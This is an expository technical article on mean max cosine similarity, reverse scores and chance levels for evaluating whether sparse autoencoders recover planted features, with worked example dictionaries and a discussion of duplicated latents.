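# Mean max cosine similarity and rival scores for dictionary recovery

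## Planted features, learned dictionaries and what a score has to compare

Mean max cosine similarity is a score for dictionary learning methods, which fit a set of directions (the dictionary) to a large collection of vectors so that each vector is close to a sum of only a few of those directions. Researchers use these methods, above all the sparse autoencoder, to break a neural network's internal activity into parts that a person can understand. To test a method, they run it on artificial vectors built from directions they chose, then compare the learned directions with the chosen ones. They usually summarize this comparison with mean max cosine similarity, but there are several rival scores, and different scores can give very different results for the same dictionary.

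### Why researchers want directions

At each layer, a language model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers called the activation vector. Individual entries are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). An activation vector is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a coefficient that is zero for most features and positive for a few. Some directions must overlap, because a 100-dimensional space has room for at most 100 mutually perpendicular ones.

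Anyone who knew the directions could use them in two ways, and *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on interpretability research, uses both. The first is to read a feature's coefficient, which measures how strongly a text expresses a concept. The second is to add the direction to the model's hidden state while the model generates text, which shows how the feature affects the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of short notes from the company's interpretability team, describes how the team starts from transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and looks for the features active in them, such as distress or awareness of being under evaluation. The team can then use those features to monitor other transcripts, or to build graphs that trace how a behaviour came about. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 lists sparse autoencoder features among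 the tools used in the alignment assessment.

All of this assumes that the learned directions are the right ones, but nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check them against. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, point out that without such a list researchers cannot diagnose why a sparse autoencoder scores badly. Researchers can still check whether two training runs on a real network agree. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use that test for this reason and treat agreement as a prerequisite for finding the true features. Agreement does not show that the features are correct, because two runs can agree on the same wrong answer.

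### Artificial data with an answer key

An experimenter can get around the problem by making the data. The recipe starts with N directions of length one, f1 to fN, in a space of n dimensions. These are the planted features. For every sample a random draw decides which planted features fire, meaning that they get a nonzero coefficient, and how large each coefficient is. The sample is the sum

x = c1·f1 + c2·f2 + … + cN·fN,

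sometimes with a constant vector on top. The dictionary-learning method receives only the samples x. The experimenter keeps both the directions f and the coefficients c, and so has a complete answer key.

N is usually larger than n, to imitate superposition. An early example in the interpretability literature is Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). Its toy data had twice as many planted features as dimensions, with some features firing more often than others and some tending to fire together. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a simpler generator with the same ratio. It plants 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, and exactly five fire on each sample, with coefficients of at least 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues object that a ratio of two makes recovery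 easier than it is in practice, where sparse autoencoders have at least 32 times as many dictionary entries as the activation vector has dimensions. They planted 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 firing per sample on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's large benchmark has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions.

Success on artificial data is weaker evidence than failure about how a method will do on a language model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that a recovery result holds for the generator that produced the data, and that extending it to a trained network would require knowing how features fire there. But the artificial samples are sums of a few directions, which is the situation sparse autoencoders were designed for, so a method that cannot find the directions there is unlikely to work on a language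 model.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network in two parts. The encoder multiplies the sample x by a matrix, adds a constant, and applies a function that sets most of the results to zero and leaves none negative. The outcome is the code, a list of coefficients z1 to zL, one for each of the autoencoder's L latents. The decoder then multiplies each coefficient by the direction of its latent and adds everything up:

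x̂ = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + zL·dL (plus a constant).

The directions d1 to dL are the columns of the decoder matrix and together form the learned dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to bring the reconstruction x̂ close to x in squared distance while keeping the code sparse. Some versions enforce sparsity by penalizing the sum of the coefficients, while others, such as TopK, keep only the k largest coefficients. L0 is the average number of latents that fire per sample, and the term is also used for the planted features.

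The two sums above have the same form, so we can hope that the d's will match the f's, but the training objective does not refer to the f's. Conjecture's researchers reported slight surprise that the decoder columns came close to the planted features at all, since they could imagine an autoencoder reconstructing well with the wrong directions. When the sparsity penalty was too weak, their autoencoders did reconstruct well but recovered the features poorly. Low training error therefore cannot replace a direct comparison of the two sets of directions.

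### The table of cosines, and why order is a problem

The standard way to compare two directions is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(f, d) = (f · d) / (‖f‖ ‖d‖).

The cosine of two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores their lengths, as it should, because the length of a decoder column carries no information. Doubling a column and halving its coefficient on every sample leaves the reconstruction unchanged. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) removes this freedom in the usual way, by scaling every column to length one and rescaling the coefficients to compensate. For vectors of length one, the cosine is the dot product.

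With N planted features and L latents there are N × L cosines, and the natural way to lay them out is a table with a row for each planted feature and a column for each latent. Papers often print it as a heat map. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, takes a clear diagonal in such a map, with little off it, as the sign that an autoencoder has found the planted features. But a diagonal appears only if the latents happen to stand in the right order. Here is the table for four mutually perpendicular planted features, e1 to e4, and an autoencoder that has learned all of them perfectly:

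| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| e2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| e4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing latent 1 with e1, latent 2 with e2 and so on gives four zeros for a flawless dictionary. The order of the latents is arbitrary and depends on the random values from which training starts. Swapping two decoder columns along with the matching entries of the code leaves the sum unchanged, so latent 7 is no more likely to match planted feature 7 than any other planted feature.

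More data or better training would not fix this. *BLISS* (2026), a paper on a related problem in signal processing, calls two solutions "scale-permutation equivalent" when reordering and rescaling turn one into the other. According to *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), even an autoencoder with zero reconstruction error and exactly the prescribed sparsity has features that are unique only up to that equivalence.

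Nelson and colleagues also treat a difference in sign as harmless, because a reversed direction with a negative coefficient contributes the same as the original with a positive one. This holds only if codes can contain negative numbers, which most sparse autoencoders don't allow. Korznikov and colleagues use the plain cosine, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use its absolute value, which gives full credit to a latent that points in the direction opposite to the planted feature.

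The ordering problem is easy to fix in a toy experiment. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) rearranges the latents before plotting so that their numbering matches that of the features. With thousands of latents, some close to two planted features and some close to none, there may be no obviously right order, and the number of latents may differ from the number of planted features. Every score therefore needs a rule for which entries of the table to use. Mean max cosine similarity averages the largest entry in each row. Other scores start from the columns, or allow each latent only one partner.

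### Directions and codes are separate things to recover

The table of cosines compares only directions. The experimenter also knows when each planted feature fired and how strongly, and the code may be wrong about that even where the directions are right. Suvorikova and colleagues define a latent as a direction together with the coefficients it takes across samples, and prove that similarity in one places no constraint on similarity in the other, even when reconstruction is exact. They prove this with two examples. In the first, all samples lie along a single direction, and one latent fires when the coefficient is at most 2 while another fires when it is larger. The latents have identical directions but never fire together. In the second, two perpendicular directions always occur together with equal coefficients, so their latents have identical firing patterns but a cosine of zero.

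Recovering the correct dictionary does not determine the code either. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different latents on some samples.

In trained autoencoders too, a latent can have the right direction but fail to fire when it should. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, planted four perpendicular features of magnitude 1 in 50 dimensions and trained an autoencoder with four latents. It recovered all four features when they fired independently. The researchers then changed the data so that feature 1 fired only when feature 0 did. The latent for feature 0 kept a perfect decoder direction but stopped firing when feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 had taken on part of feature 0's direction and represented both features. Decoder cosines reveal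 the changed direction of the latent for feature 1, but not the missed firings of the latent for feature 0.

### Five small dictionaries

A small example lets us work out every score by hand. The four planted features, e1 to e4, are perpendicular unit vectors in a six-dimensional space, and the two remaining axes, e5 and e6, are unused. Each planted feature fires on a sample with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and always with coefficient 1. About 66% of samples are therefore zero, 29% contain one feature and 5% contain two or more. The lack of superposition is unrealistic, but it means that overlap between the planted features can't cause any fault in a dictionary.

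| Dictionary | Latent directions | When the latents fire |
|---|---|---|
| A | e1, e2, e3, e4 | Each with its own feature |
| B | e1, e1, e1, e2, e3, e4 | The three copies of e1 take equal shares of its firings, one copy at a time; the others fire with their own features |
| C | (e1+e2)/√2, (e3+e4)/√2, e5, e6 | The first when e1 or e2 fires, the second when e3 or e4 fires, the last two never |
| D | (e1+e2)/√2, (e1−e2)/√2, (e3+e4)/√2, (e3−e4)/√2 | Left undefined |
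| E | e1, e2, e3, e4 | The latent along e1 fires when e2 does, e2's when e3 does, e3's when e4 does, e4's when e1 does |

A and B both reconstruct every sample exactly, so they have the same training error. C cannot separate the features it has merged, so its best reconstruction of a sample that contains only e1 is half of e1 plus half of e2.

D is used only for direction scores. Its first two latents span the same plane as e1 and e2 but are rotated by 45 degrees, and writing e2 in terms of them requires a negative coefficient on the second, which an ordinary sparse autoencoder cannot produce. E is an artificial case, included because its decoder is identical to A's. Ordinary training would not produce E, because its average squared error is 0.72, compared with 0.4 for an autoencoder that always returns zero.

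Of the five dictionaries, A surely counts as recovery. B contains every planted direction, but it has three copies of e1, and someone who found only one of them would think the feature was rarer than it is. It is debatable whether a score should penalize that. C has no latent for any single planted feature, but each of its working latents lies within 45 degrees of two of them, which may or may not deserve partial credit. The same doubt applies to D, which has four working latents to C's two but also isolates no planted feature. E contains all the right directions for a researcher who wants to steer a model, but a researcher who used it to monitor a model would watch the wrong feature every time.

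## Mean max cosine similarity: definition, origin and chance level

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) takes the largest entry in each row of the table of cosines and averages these entries over the planted features. With planted features f1 to fN and latent directions d1 to dL, the formula is

MMCS = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ),

where i runs over the planted features and j over the latents. With every decoder column scaled to length one, a single matrix multiplication fills the whole table, and what remains is to find the largest number in each row and average the N results. Robert Huben, in the explainer *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, points out that the result stays the same when someone reorders the latents or multiplies a column by a positive number.

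Dictionary C, with its two merged latents and two unused ones, shows the procedure at work:

| | (e1+e2)/√2 | (e3+e4)/√2 | e5 | e6 | Largest in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.707 |
| e2 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.707 |
| e3 | 0 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 | 0.707 |
| e4 | 0 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 | 0.707 |
| Largest in column | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 | |

The MMCS of C is the average of the last column, 0.707. Two planted features can share the same best latent, as e1 and e2 do here. The columns for e5 and e6 don't affect the result.

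### The reverse score

Averaging the bottom row of the table instead gives the reverse MMCS, which compares each latent with its nearest planted feature:

reverse MMCS = (1/L) · Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ).

For C this is (0.707 + 0.707 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.354. The scores of all five dictionaries are below, along with those of a sixth whose four latents all point along e1.

| Dictionary | MMCS | Reverse MMCS |
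|---|---|---|
| A (perfect) | 1 | 1 |
| B (e1 three times) | 1 | 1 |
| C (two merged latents, two unused) | 0.707 | 0.354 |
| D (rotated pairs) | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| E (right directions, wrong firing) | 1 | 1 |
| Four copies of e1 | 0.25 | 1 |

MMCS is a coverage score, which is high when every planted feature has a latent close to it, whatever the other latents look like. The reverse score measures purity. It is high when every latent is close to some planted feature, even if the dictionary misses most of the features. The dictionary with four copies of e1 gets a perfect purity score because every latent exactly matches a planted feature, even though it misses three of the four features.

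Neither average distinguishes A from B or E. The extra copies in B are close to a planted feature, and every other planted feature is still covered. E differs from A only in its codes, which neither average uses.

The reverse score also depends on whether latents that never fire ("dead" latents) are included in the average. C's two dead latents cause no problems for anyone reading the codes, but they halve its purity. Removing them before averaging raises C's reverse MMCS to 0.707, the same as D's. Either convention is defensible, but a paper that reports a reverse score should state which one it uses.

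A paper that reports MMCS should also say which dictionary it averaged over, because "the MMCS between two dictionaries" could mean either average. *Group-SAE* (2024), which used the score to compare two sets of autoencoders trained on the same language models, states its choice. For each latent of the baseline autoencoder, it found the cosine similarity to the closest latent in the replacement, which took less compute to train, and then averaged these similarities over the baseline's latents. This measures how much of the baseline survived in the replacement, whereas averaging over the replacement's latents would have measured how much of the replacement was already in the baseline.

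### Conjecture's experiment

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge defined MMCS in December 2022, in an interim report from Conjecture, an AI safety company. They wanted to know whether a very simple sparse autoencoder could find planted features. For these features, they drew 512 directions uniformly from the unit sphere in 256 dimensions. An average of five features were active in each sample, each with a coefficient drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

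The firing pattern was more elaborate than in most toy data of the time. To make some features tend to fire together, the researchers drew a vector from a multivariate normal distribution with a random covariance matrix, then converted each entry to its percentile and used that as a firing probability. They made the probabilities decay exponentially along the list of features, so that some features were much rarer than others, and rescaled them to keep the average number of active features at five. Given these probabilities, each feature fired independently, so features were correlated only through their probabilities.

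The autoencoder had one hidden layer, decoder columns of length one, and a penalty on the sum of its coefficients (an L1 penalty). With 512 latents, the same as the number of planted features, MMCS was high for penalty strengths from about 0.03 to 0.3. Too many latents fired below that range and too few above it. The width of the range was encouraging because nobody can tune the penalty on a real network by computing MMCS against the true features.

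The number of true features in a real network is also unknown, so the researchers varied the number of latents while keeping the penalty fixed at 0.1. Dictionaries from one to eight times the true size (512 to 4,096 latents) recovered the planted features almost completely. MMCS declined slowly for larger dictionaries.

This experiment explains the choice of score. It tested whether the planted features were present somewhere in a dictionary that was deliberately too large. It also compared dictionaries of very different sizes, so it needed a score that is defined when N and L differ. Conjecture's researchers noted that MMCS can be computed in this case because it ignores every latent that is not the best match for some planted feature. A purity score would have penalized the large dictionaries for latents that nobody expected to be useful. The researchers also noted that MMCS does not detect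 redundant copies, and gave this as a reason to look for a better score.

Part of the decline in very large dictionaries may come from the training objective rather than from surplus latents. The objective divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents, so at a nominal strength of 0.1, each coefficient in a dictionary of 4,096 was penalized an eighth as much as in a dictionary of 512. According to the report, larger dictionaries needed larger penalties. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, a follow-up by independent researchers, traced this pattern to the division. Once they removed it, one penalty worked across a broad range of sizes.

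*[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* replicated the main result on planted features and released its code, which the original team could not do because theirs was proprietary. It also mentions replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge also computed MMCS between learned dictionaries of different sizes, hoping that agreement between them would reveal the right settings for a real network, where the true features aren't known. Huben had some doubts about the toy version of this test, because in their plot the highest agreement seemed to belong to a dictionary half the true size. Huben guessed that a small dictionary learns the most common features first, and that a larger one contains them too. A score that measures how well the larger dictionary covers the small one would then be high, because only those common features need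 a match.

### Choices that papers leave unstated

Two papers can report the same MMCS but have calculated different things. One difference is that Korznikov and colleagues keep the sign of the cosine, following the Conjecture definition, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take its absolute value. Suppose we replace the latent along e1 in dictionary A with one along −e1. The other three latents are perpendicular to e1, so its highest signed cosine is 0 and MMCS drops to 0.75, whereas with absolute values MMCS stays at 1.

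The plain cosine is better if the codes cannot be negative, because the altered dictionary then cannot represent e1. The choice is less clear when the planted coefficients take both signs. *Position* (2025), which argues that autoencoders should find the same features on every training run, draws the coefficients in its synthetic test from a normal distribution centred on zero. A planted direction and its opposite then describe the same feature equally well, so the absolute value is a natural choice. But an autoencoder with nonnegative codes would need two latents, one for each sign, to represent such a feature fully, and the absolute cosine can reach its maximum with only one of them.

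Papers may also take the latent's direction from the encoder rather than the decoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched latents by encoder and by decoder direction, and some latents had different partners in the two matchings. The Conjecture report and Korznikov and colleagues used the decoder. The decoder is the right choice for planted features because the autoencoder rebuilds a sample by adding up decoder columns, just as the generator made the sample by adding up planted directions.

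The encoder has a different job, and doing it well can require a different direction. Take two planted features in a plane, 60 degrees apart:

f1 = (1, 0) and f2 = (1/2, √3/2).

To read the coefficient of f1 without interference from f2, a linear encoder needs a direction w whose dot product is 1 with f1 and 0 with f2. The only solution is w = (1, −1/√3), whose cosine with f1 is 0.866. So an autoencoder that handles both features perfectly scores 1 on its decoder and 0.866 on its encoder. The gap disappears when the features are perpendicular, as in the five example dictionaries, and grows as they overlap more.

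When there are no planted features, MMCS needs something else to compare the dictionary with. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), which credits MMCS to the Conjecture researchers, observes that work on language models commonly uses a larger learned dictionary or each latent's nearest neighbours. When the neighbours come from the same dictionary, a high value is a bad sign, because it suggests that the autoencoder has spread one feature over several similar latents. The value rose as that paper's dictionaries grew. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* instead compared autoencoders trained from different random starting points on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. A high value there meant that the autoencoders agreed, and the value fell as the dictionaries grew. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso apply nearly the same formula to the planted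 features alone, comparing each feature with all the others to measure how much they overlap. If all three measures are called "mean max cosine similarity", a reader could easily take a high value to mean the opposite of what it does.

### Cosines, angles and distances

Near a perfect match, the cosine changes very slowly with the angle, so high values make the dictionary look better than it is. A cosine of 0.9, for example, corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees. The last column of this table gives the share of a latent's squared length that is perpendicular to the planted feature, which is 1 minus the squared cosine.

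| Cosine | Angle | Distance between unit vectors | Squared length off the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.14 | 2% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.32 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.45 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.63 | 36% |
| 0.707 | 45° | 0.77 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 73° | 1.18 | 91% |

The perpendicular part matters to a researcher who wants to steer a model. A unit-length latent with cosine 0.9 to the planted feature consists of 0.9 units of that feature and 0.44 units of a perpendicular part. Adding enough of the latent to supply one full unit of the feature also adds almost half a unit of the perpendicular part. Whether that does any harm depends on what the perpendicular part is, which could be noise or another feature.

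A cosine of 0.9 is still overwhelming evidence that the latent is related to the feature. In 256 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is typically about 0.06, so 0.9 would be more than 14 standard deviations from the mean. A high cosine can therefore show that the autoencoder has detected a feature, but leave real doubt about how cleanly it has isolated that feature.

Some researchers prefer distances. A team at Anthropic, working on the same problem when the Conjecture report appeared, measured the length of the difference between the planted and the learned vector. This allows vectors that are not of length one, but it gives up the convenient scale on which 1 is perfect. For unit vectors the two approaches are closely related, since

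‖f − d‖² = ‖f‖² + ‖d‖² − 2 f·d = 2 − 2 cos(f, d).

When all vectors have unit length, the nearest latent by distance is also the nearest by cosine similarity. The average squared distance to the nearest latent is then 2 − 2·MMCS, so average squared distance and MMCS rank any set of dictionaries in the same order.

That is no longer true if the distances are averaged without squaring. Suppose every planted feature has a best cosine of 0.9 in one dictionary, while another dictionary recovers nine in ten features exactly but has only latents perpendicular to the tenth. Both have an MMCS of 0.9, but the average distance is 0.45 for the first and 0.14 for the second. An experimenter who cares about the difference has to look at the individual cosines.

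### What random directions would score

MMCS would be above zero even if training achieved nothing and the latents pointed in random directions. For each planted feature, MMCS counts only the highest cosine similarity with any of the K latents, and the highest of many random numbers is usually well above their average.

If we rotate the axes in d dimensions so that a planted feature f lies along the first one, the cosine between f and a random unit vector u is u's first coordinate. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, about 0.06 in 256 dimensions and 0.1 in 100.

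Now let M be the largest of the K cosines. The coordinate of a random unit vector has tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with variance 1/d, in the sense that for every t > 0 the average of exp(t·cos) is at most exp(t²/2d). Since exp(tM) is one of the K terms exp(t·cosⱼ), and all of these are positive, it cannot exceed their sum, whose average is at most K·exp(t²/2d). The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential, so the same limit applies to exp(t·E[M]), where E[M] is the expected value of M. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

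E[M] ≤ (ln K)/t + t/(2d).

This holds for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2d ln K), where it becomes

E[M] ≤ √(2 ln K / d).

MMCS is an average of such maxima, so its expected value for a random dictionary obeys the same bound.

The true expectation is somewhat lower. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the exact distribution. The squared cosine of two random directions follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (d − 1)/2, and raising the cumulative distribution of a single cosine to the power K gives the cumulative distribution of the largest of K cosines. The table applies the bound and the exact distribution, with plain cosines, to the sizes used in four published experiments.

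| Latents K | Dimensions d | Bound | Expected MMCS of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 256 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 3,200 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 768 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

The top row is the Conjecture experiment. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for their 768-dimensional benchmark. The bottom row uses the dimensions of the synthetic test in *Position*, which planted 16 features in 8 dimensions.

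Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also offer a shortcut, √(ln N / D), for N directions in D dimensions. It lacks the factor of 2, so it is too low. For their 16,384 planted features it gives 0.11, while the exact calculation gives about 0.15.

The bound depends far more on the number of dimensions than on the number of latents, which enters only through its logarithm. Going from 512 to 4,096 latents in 256 dimensions raises the bound from 0.22 to 0.25. So extra chances of a random match do not explain the near-complete recovery that the Conjecture researchers saw in their largest successful dictionaries. Taking absolute values has about the same effect as doubling the number of latents, and raises the bound for 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions from 0.40 to 0.42.

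In very low dimensions, the chance level is high enough to make an MMCS hard to interpret. A score of 0.6 would be a striking partial success in 768 dimensions, but 16 random directions reach it in 8 dimensions. The bound of 0.83 is well above the true chance level here, so it is better to score a few random dictionaries directly. The same caution applies to the five example dictionaries. Four random directions in six dimensions have an expected MMCS of about 0.42, so the 0.707 of C and D is less impressive than it would be if the chance level were zero.

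### A floor under every missed feature

The chance level also affects the scores of successful dictionaries. If the planted directions are random, a latent that perfectly matches one of them is still random relative to the others. A feature that the autoencoder missed will therefore have a best cosine near the chance level, from latents that match other features. With 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, the chance level is about 0.35, so a dictionary that contained exactly half of the 3,200 planted features and nothing else of value would score about 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35, or 0.68.

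The floor is lower in the large benchmark, but there the number of latents limits the score. Suppose each of the 4,096 latents exactly copies a different one of the 16,384 planted features. A quarter of the features then have a best cosine of 1 and the rest have about 0.13, for an MMCS of 0.35. The reverse MMCS is 1 because every latent matches a feature, yet the MMCS is about half that of the half-finished dictionary in 100 dimensions.

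*[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* found something like this mixture of exact and chance matches. It trained autoencoders of several sizes on a small language model's 128-dimensional activations and computed each latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in a larger dictionary. For a dictionary of 1,024 latents compared with one of 8,192, these maximum cosines formed two peaks, one near 1 and one near 0.3. The lower peak is close to what random directions would produce, since the expected maximum for 8,192 random directions in 128 dimensions is about 0.33 and the bound is 0.38.

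The mean of such a distribution describes hardly any of the latents in it. As the dictionaries in that experiment grew, the number of latents with a close counterpart rose, but the number of unrelated latents rose faster. The mean can therefore fall even as the autoencoder finds more directions that recur. The experiment had no planted features, so the upper peak shows at most that some directions recur. The mean can fall in the same way when latents are compared with planted features, and a histogram of the best cosines would show the two groups.

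If matches really were all or nothing, we could undo the effect of chance. Let p be the share of planted features found exactly and c the chance level for the rest. Then MMCS = p + (1 − p)·c, which gives

p = (MMCS − c)/(1 − c).

By this formula, a score of 0.6 would mean recovering 54% of the features with 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions, 38% with 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, and none with 16 latents in 8 dimensions. The formula is too crude to measure recovery, because real dictionaries also contain near misses, but it gives an idea of how much recovery can differ at the same score.

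Equal scores from different set-ups therefore do not mean equal recovery, even when the papers use the same conventions for signs, decoders and the direction of the average. Shi and colleagues give the same warning about published recovery percentages, which do not measure a common rate because they come from different generators, architectures and matching rules. Comparing methods on the same data with the same number of latents avoids most of the problem. Where that is impossible, researchers should at least report the score of a random dictionary of the same size next to their own, which takes one extra matrix multiplication.

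## Duplicated latents

Dictionary B gets a perfect MMCS and a perfect reverse MMCS, although half of its latents point along e1. Extra copies are harmless if they never fire. In B, however, the copies divide one feature's firings between them, so each copy gives a misleading impression of the feature. In a dictionary with no latents to spare, a copy also leaves another feature without a latent.

| Dictionary | Latent directions | How the copies fire | MMCS | Reverse MMCS |
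|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with two spares | e1, e1, e1, e2, e3, e4 | One copy of e1 does all the work, the other two never fire | 1 | 1 |
| B | e1, e1, e1, e2, e3, e4 | The three copies take turns | 1 | 1 |
| Crowded | e1, e1, e2, e3 | The two copies take turns | 0.75 | 1 |

The first two dictionaries have identical decoders, so any score based on directions alone is the same for both. MMCS does reflect the crowding in the third dictionary, because no latent there points along e4 and that row of the table of cosines contributes zero. But we cannot tell from MMCS that a copy is the cause, because MMCS stays at 0.75 if we replace the second e1 with the unused axis e5. The same replacement lowers the reverse MMCS from 1 to 0.75, so a copy scores higher on that measure than a direction that matches nothing, although neither adds a feature.

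Copies can even raise the reverse score. A dictionary of e1 and the merged latent (e2+e3)/√2 has a reverse MMCS of 0.85. Adding two more copies of e1 raises it to 0.93 and leaves MMCS unchanged at 0.60.

### Why training produces copies

Dictionaries A and B have the same reconstruction error. Their L0 is also the same, 0.4, because only one copy of e1 fires at a time. Neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty therefore favours A. More generally, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that the standard sparse autoencoder objective does not directly penalize similar decoder directions, so they can persist.

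They argue that sparsity discourages copies that fire together. Two latents with nearly the same encoder weights fire on the same inputs, so merging them would leave the reconstruction unchanged and reduce the sparsity penalty. This argument holds for methods that limit the number of firing latents, such as TopK, where two copies use up two of the k places. It fails for exact copies under an L1 penalty. If two unit-length latents along e1 each fire with coefficient 1/2 whenever e1 does, the penalty is 1/2 + 1/2, the same as for a single latent with coefficient 1.

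An experiment in *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) fits this reasoning. The paper's method computes each code by solving an optimization problem with an L1 penalty. One version, trained on the image model CLIP, produced 5,564 near-duplicates among 12,288 latents. Adding a second penalty on similar directions, applied only to latents that fire on the same sample, reduced that number to 1. On the language model Pythia-160M, the number fell from 3,191 to 0. The second penalty doesn't affect copies that never fire together, like those in B, which suggests that most of the duplicates had fired on the same samples.

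Copies also arise when a dictionary has more latents than there are features to learn. Zhang and Wang reason that the extra latents either die or duplicate features that already have a latent. Many training recipes include a term that revives dead latents. Zhang and Wang suggest that such terms may favour copies that split a feature's firings between them, since this keeps more latents alive without worsening reconstruction or sparsity.

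Crowding is harder to explain because it does increase the error. The crowded dictionary has an average squared error of 0.1, all of it from samples that contain e4, and moving one copy of e1 to e4 would reduce the error to zero. But training improves a dictionary in small steps, and it can stop at a solution that no small step improves. *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning* (Sulam, You and Zhu, 2020) gives this as a reason practical algorithms can miss the planted dictionary even when it would fit the data perfectly.

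Some architectures need duplicate latents. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) saved computation by splitting the autoencoder into small "experts" and sending each activation vector to only one of them. If a feature occurs in vectors that go to different experts, each of those experts has to learn it. The paper counted the latents whose nearest neighbour in the same dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.9. On GPT-2 small, these made up about 0% of the latents in an ordinary TopK autoencoder and 5 to 10% in Switch autoencoders with the same total number of latents. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) used the same measure and found far fewer near-copies when at least two experts processed each vector.

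### What copies do to a reader

Each copy of e1 in B fires on 3.3% of samples, while e1 itself fires on 10%. A monitor built on one copy would therefore miss two thirds of the feature's occurrences. Someone who counted the latents would conclude that the data contained six features.

B divides the firings at random, but a trained autoencoder may divide them by context. Zhang and Wang call this "feature sharding". In their hypothetical example, several latents write the same colour direction, but one fires when colour appears alongside gendered language and another when it appears in a particular grammatical role. A researcher who traced a model's output back to one of these latents would attribute the output to that narrow combination, when the model was using colour in general.

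They also give a real example, from a TopK autoencoder with about 65,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M. One latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In the sample studied, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. The researchers added each latent's direction to the model's activations at places where neither latent was firing. Both additions raised the model's score for the word "aim" by similar amounts, and their effects on the output had a cosine similarity of 0.94. Someone who labelled these latents from the text they fire on would have no reason to suspect that they do nearly the same thing.

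However, the two directions have a cosine of only 0.74, so 45% of the squared length of one is perpendicular to the other. They could be two related features rather than one feature split in half, and without planted features we can't tell which. Choi and colleagues found several cases where a cosine of this size linked a broad latent to more specific ones. In CLIP, a latent for beer bottles in one dictionary had a cosine above 0.7 with each of five latents in another. The five responded to details such as bottle necks and bubbles, and had cosines of only about 0.5 with one another.

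Across a larger set of near-copies (pairs of latents with similar decoder directions), Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly at positions where the other also fired. In the median autoencoder, the quarter of latents that contribute most to the codes had 1.64 times as many near-copies each as the average latent. Researchers are most likely to come across these latents when explaining an output.

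### When surplus latents are no failure

There are good reasons to ignore copies altogether. If every planted feature has a latent, the method has recovered them all, and the extra latents may even have helped. Sulam and colleagues tested whether extra latents help, using 70 planted directions in 50 dimensions, with three firing on each sample. They measured recovery by the average squared distance from each planted direction to the nearest learned one, ignoring sign, which amounts to MMCS with absolute cosines. They trained dictionaries with between 70 and 500 directions on 300 samples. Recovery improved as the dictionary grew beyond the true size, until there was too little data to train the larger ones.

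The researchers could also remove the surplus learned directions without comparing them to the planted ones. In a dictionary of 100 directions, each learned direction was either very close to a planted one or far from all of them, and the close ones appeared in many more codes. Keeping the 70 most used directions gave better recovery than training with 70 from the start, though somewhat worse than keeping all 100.

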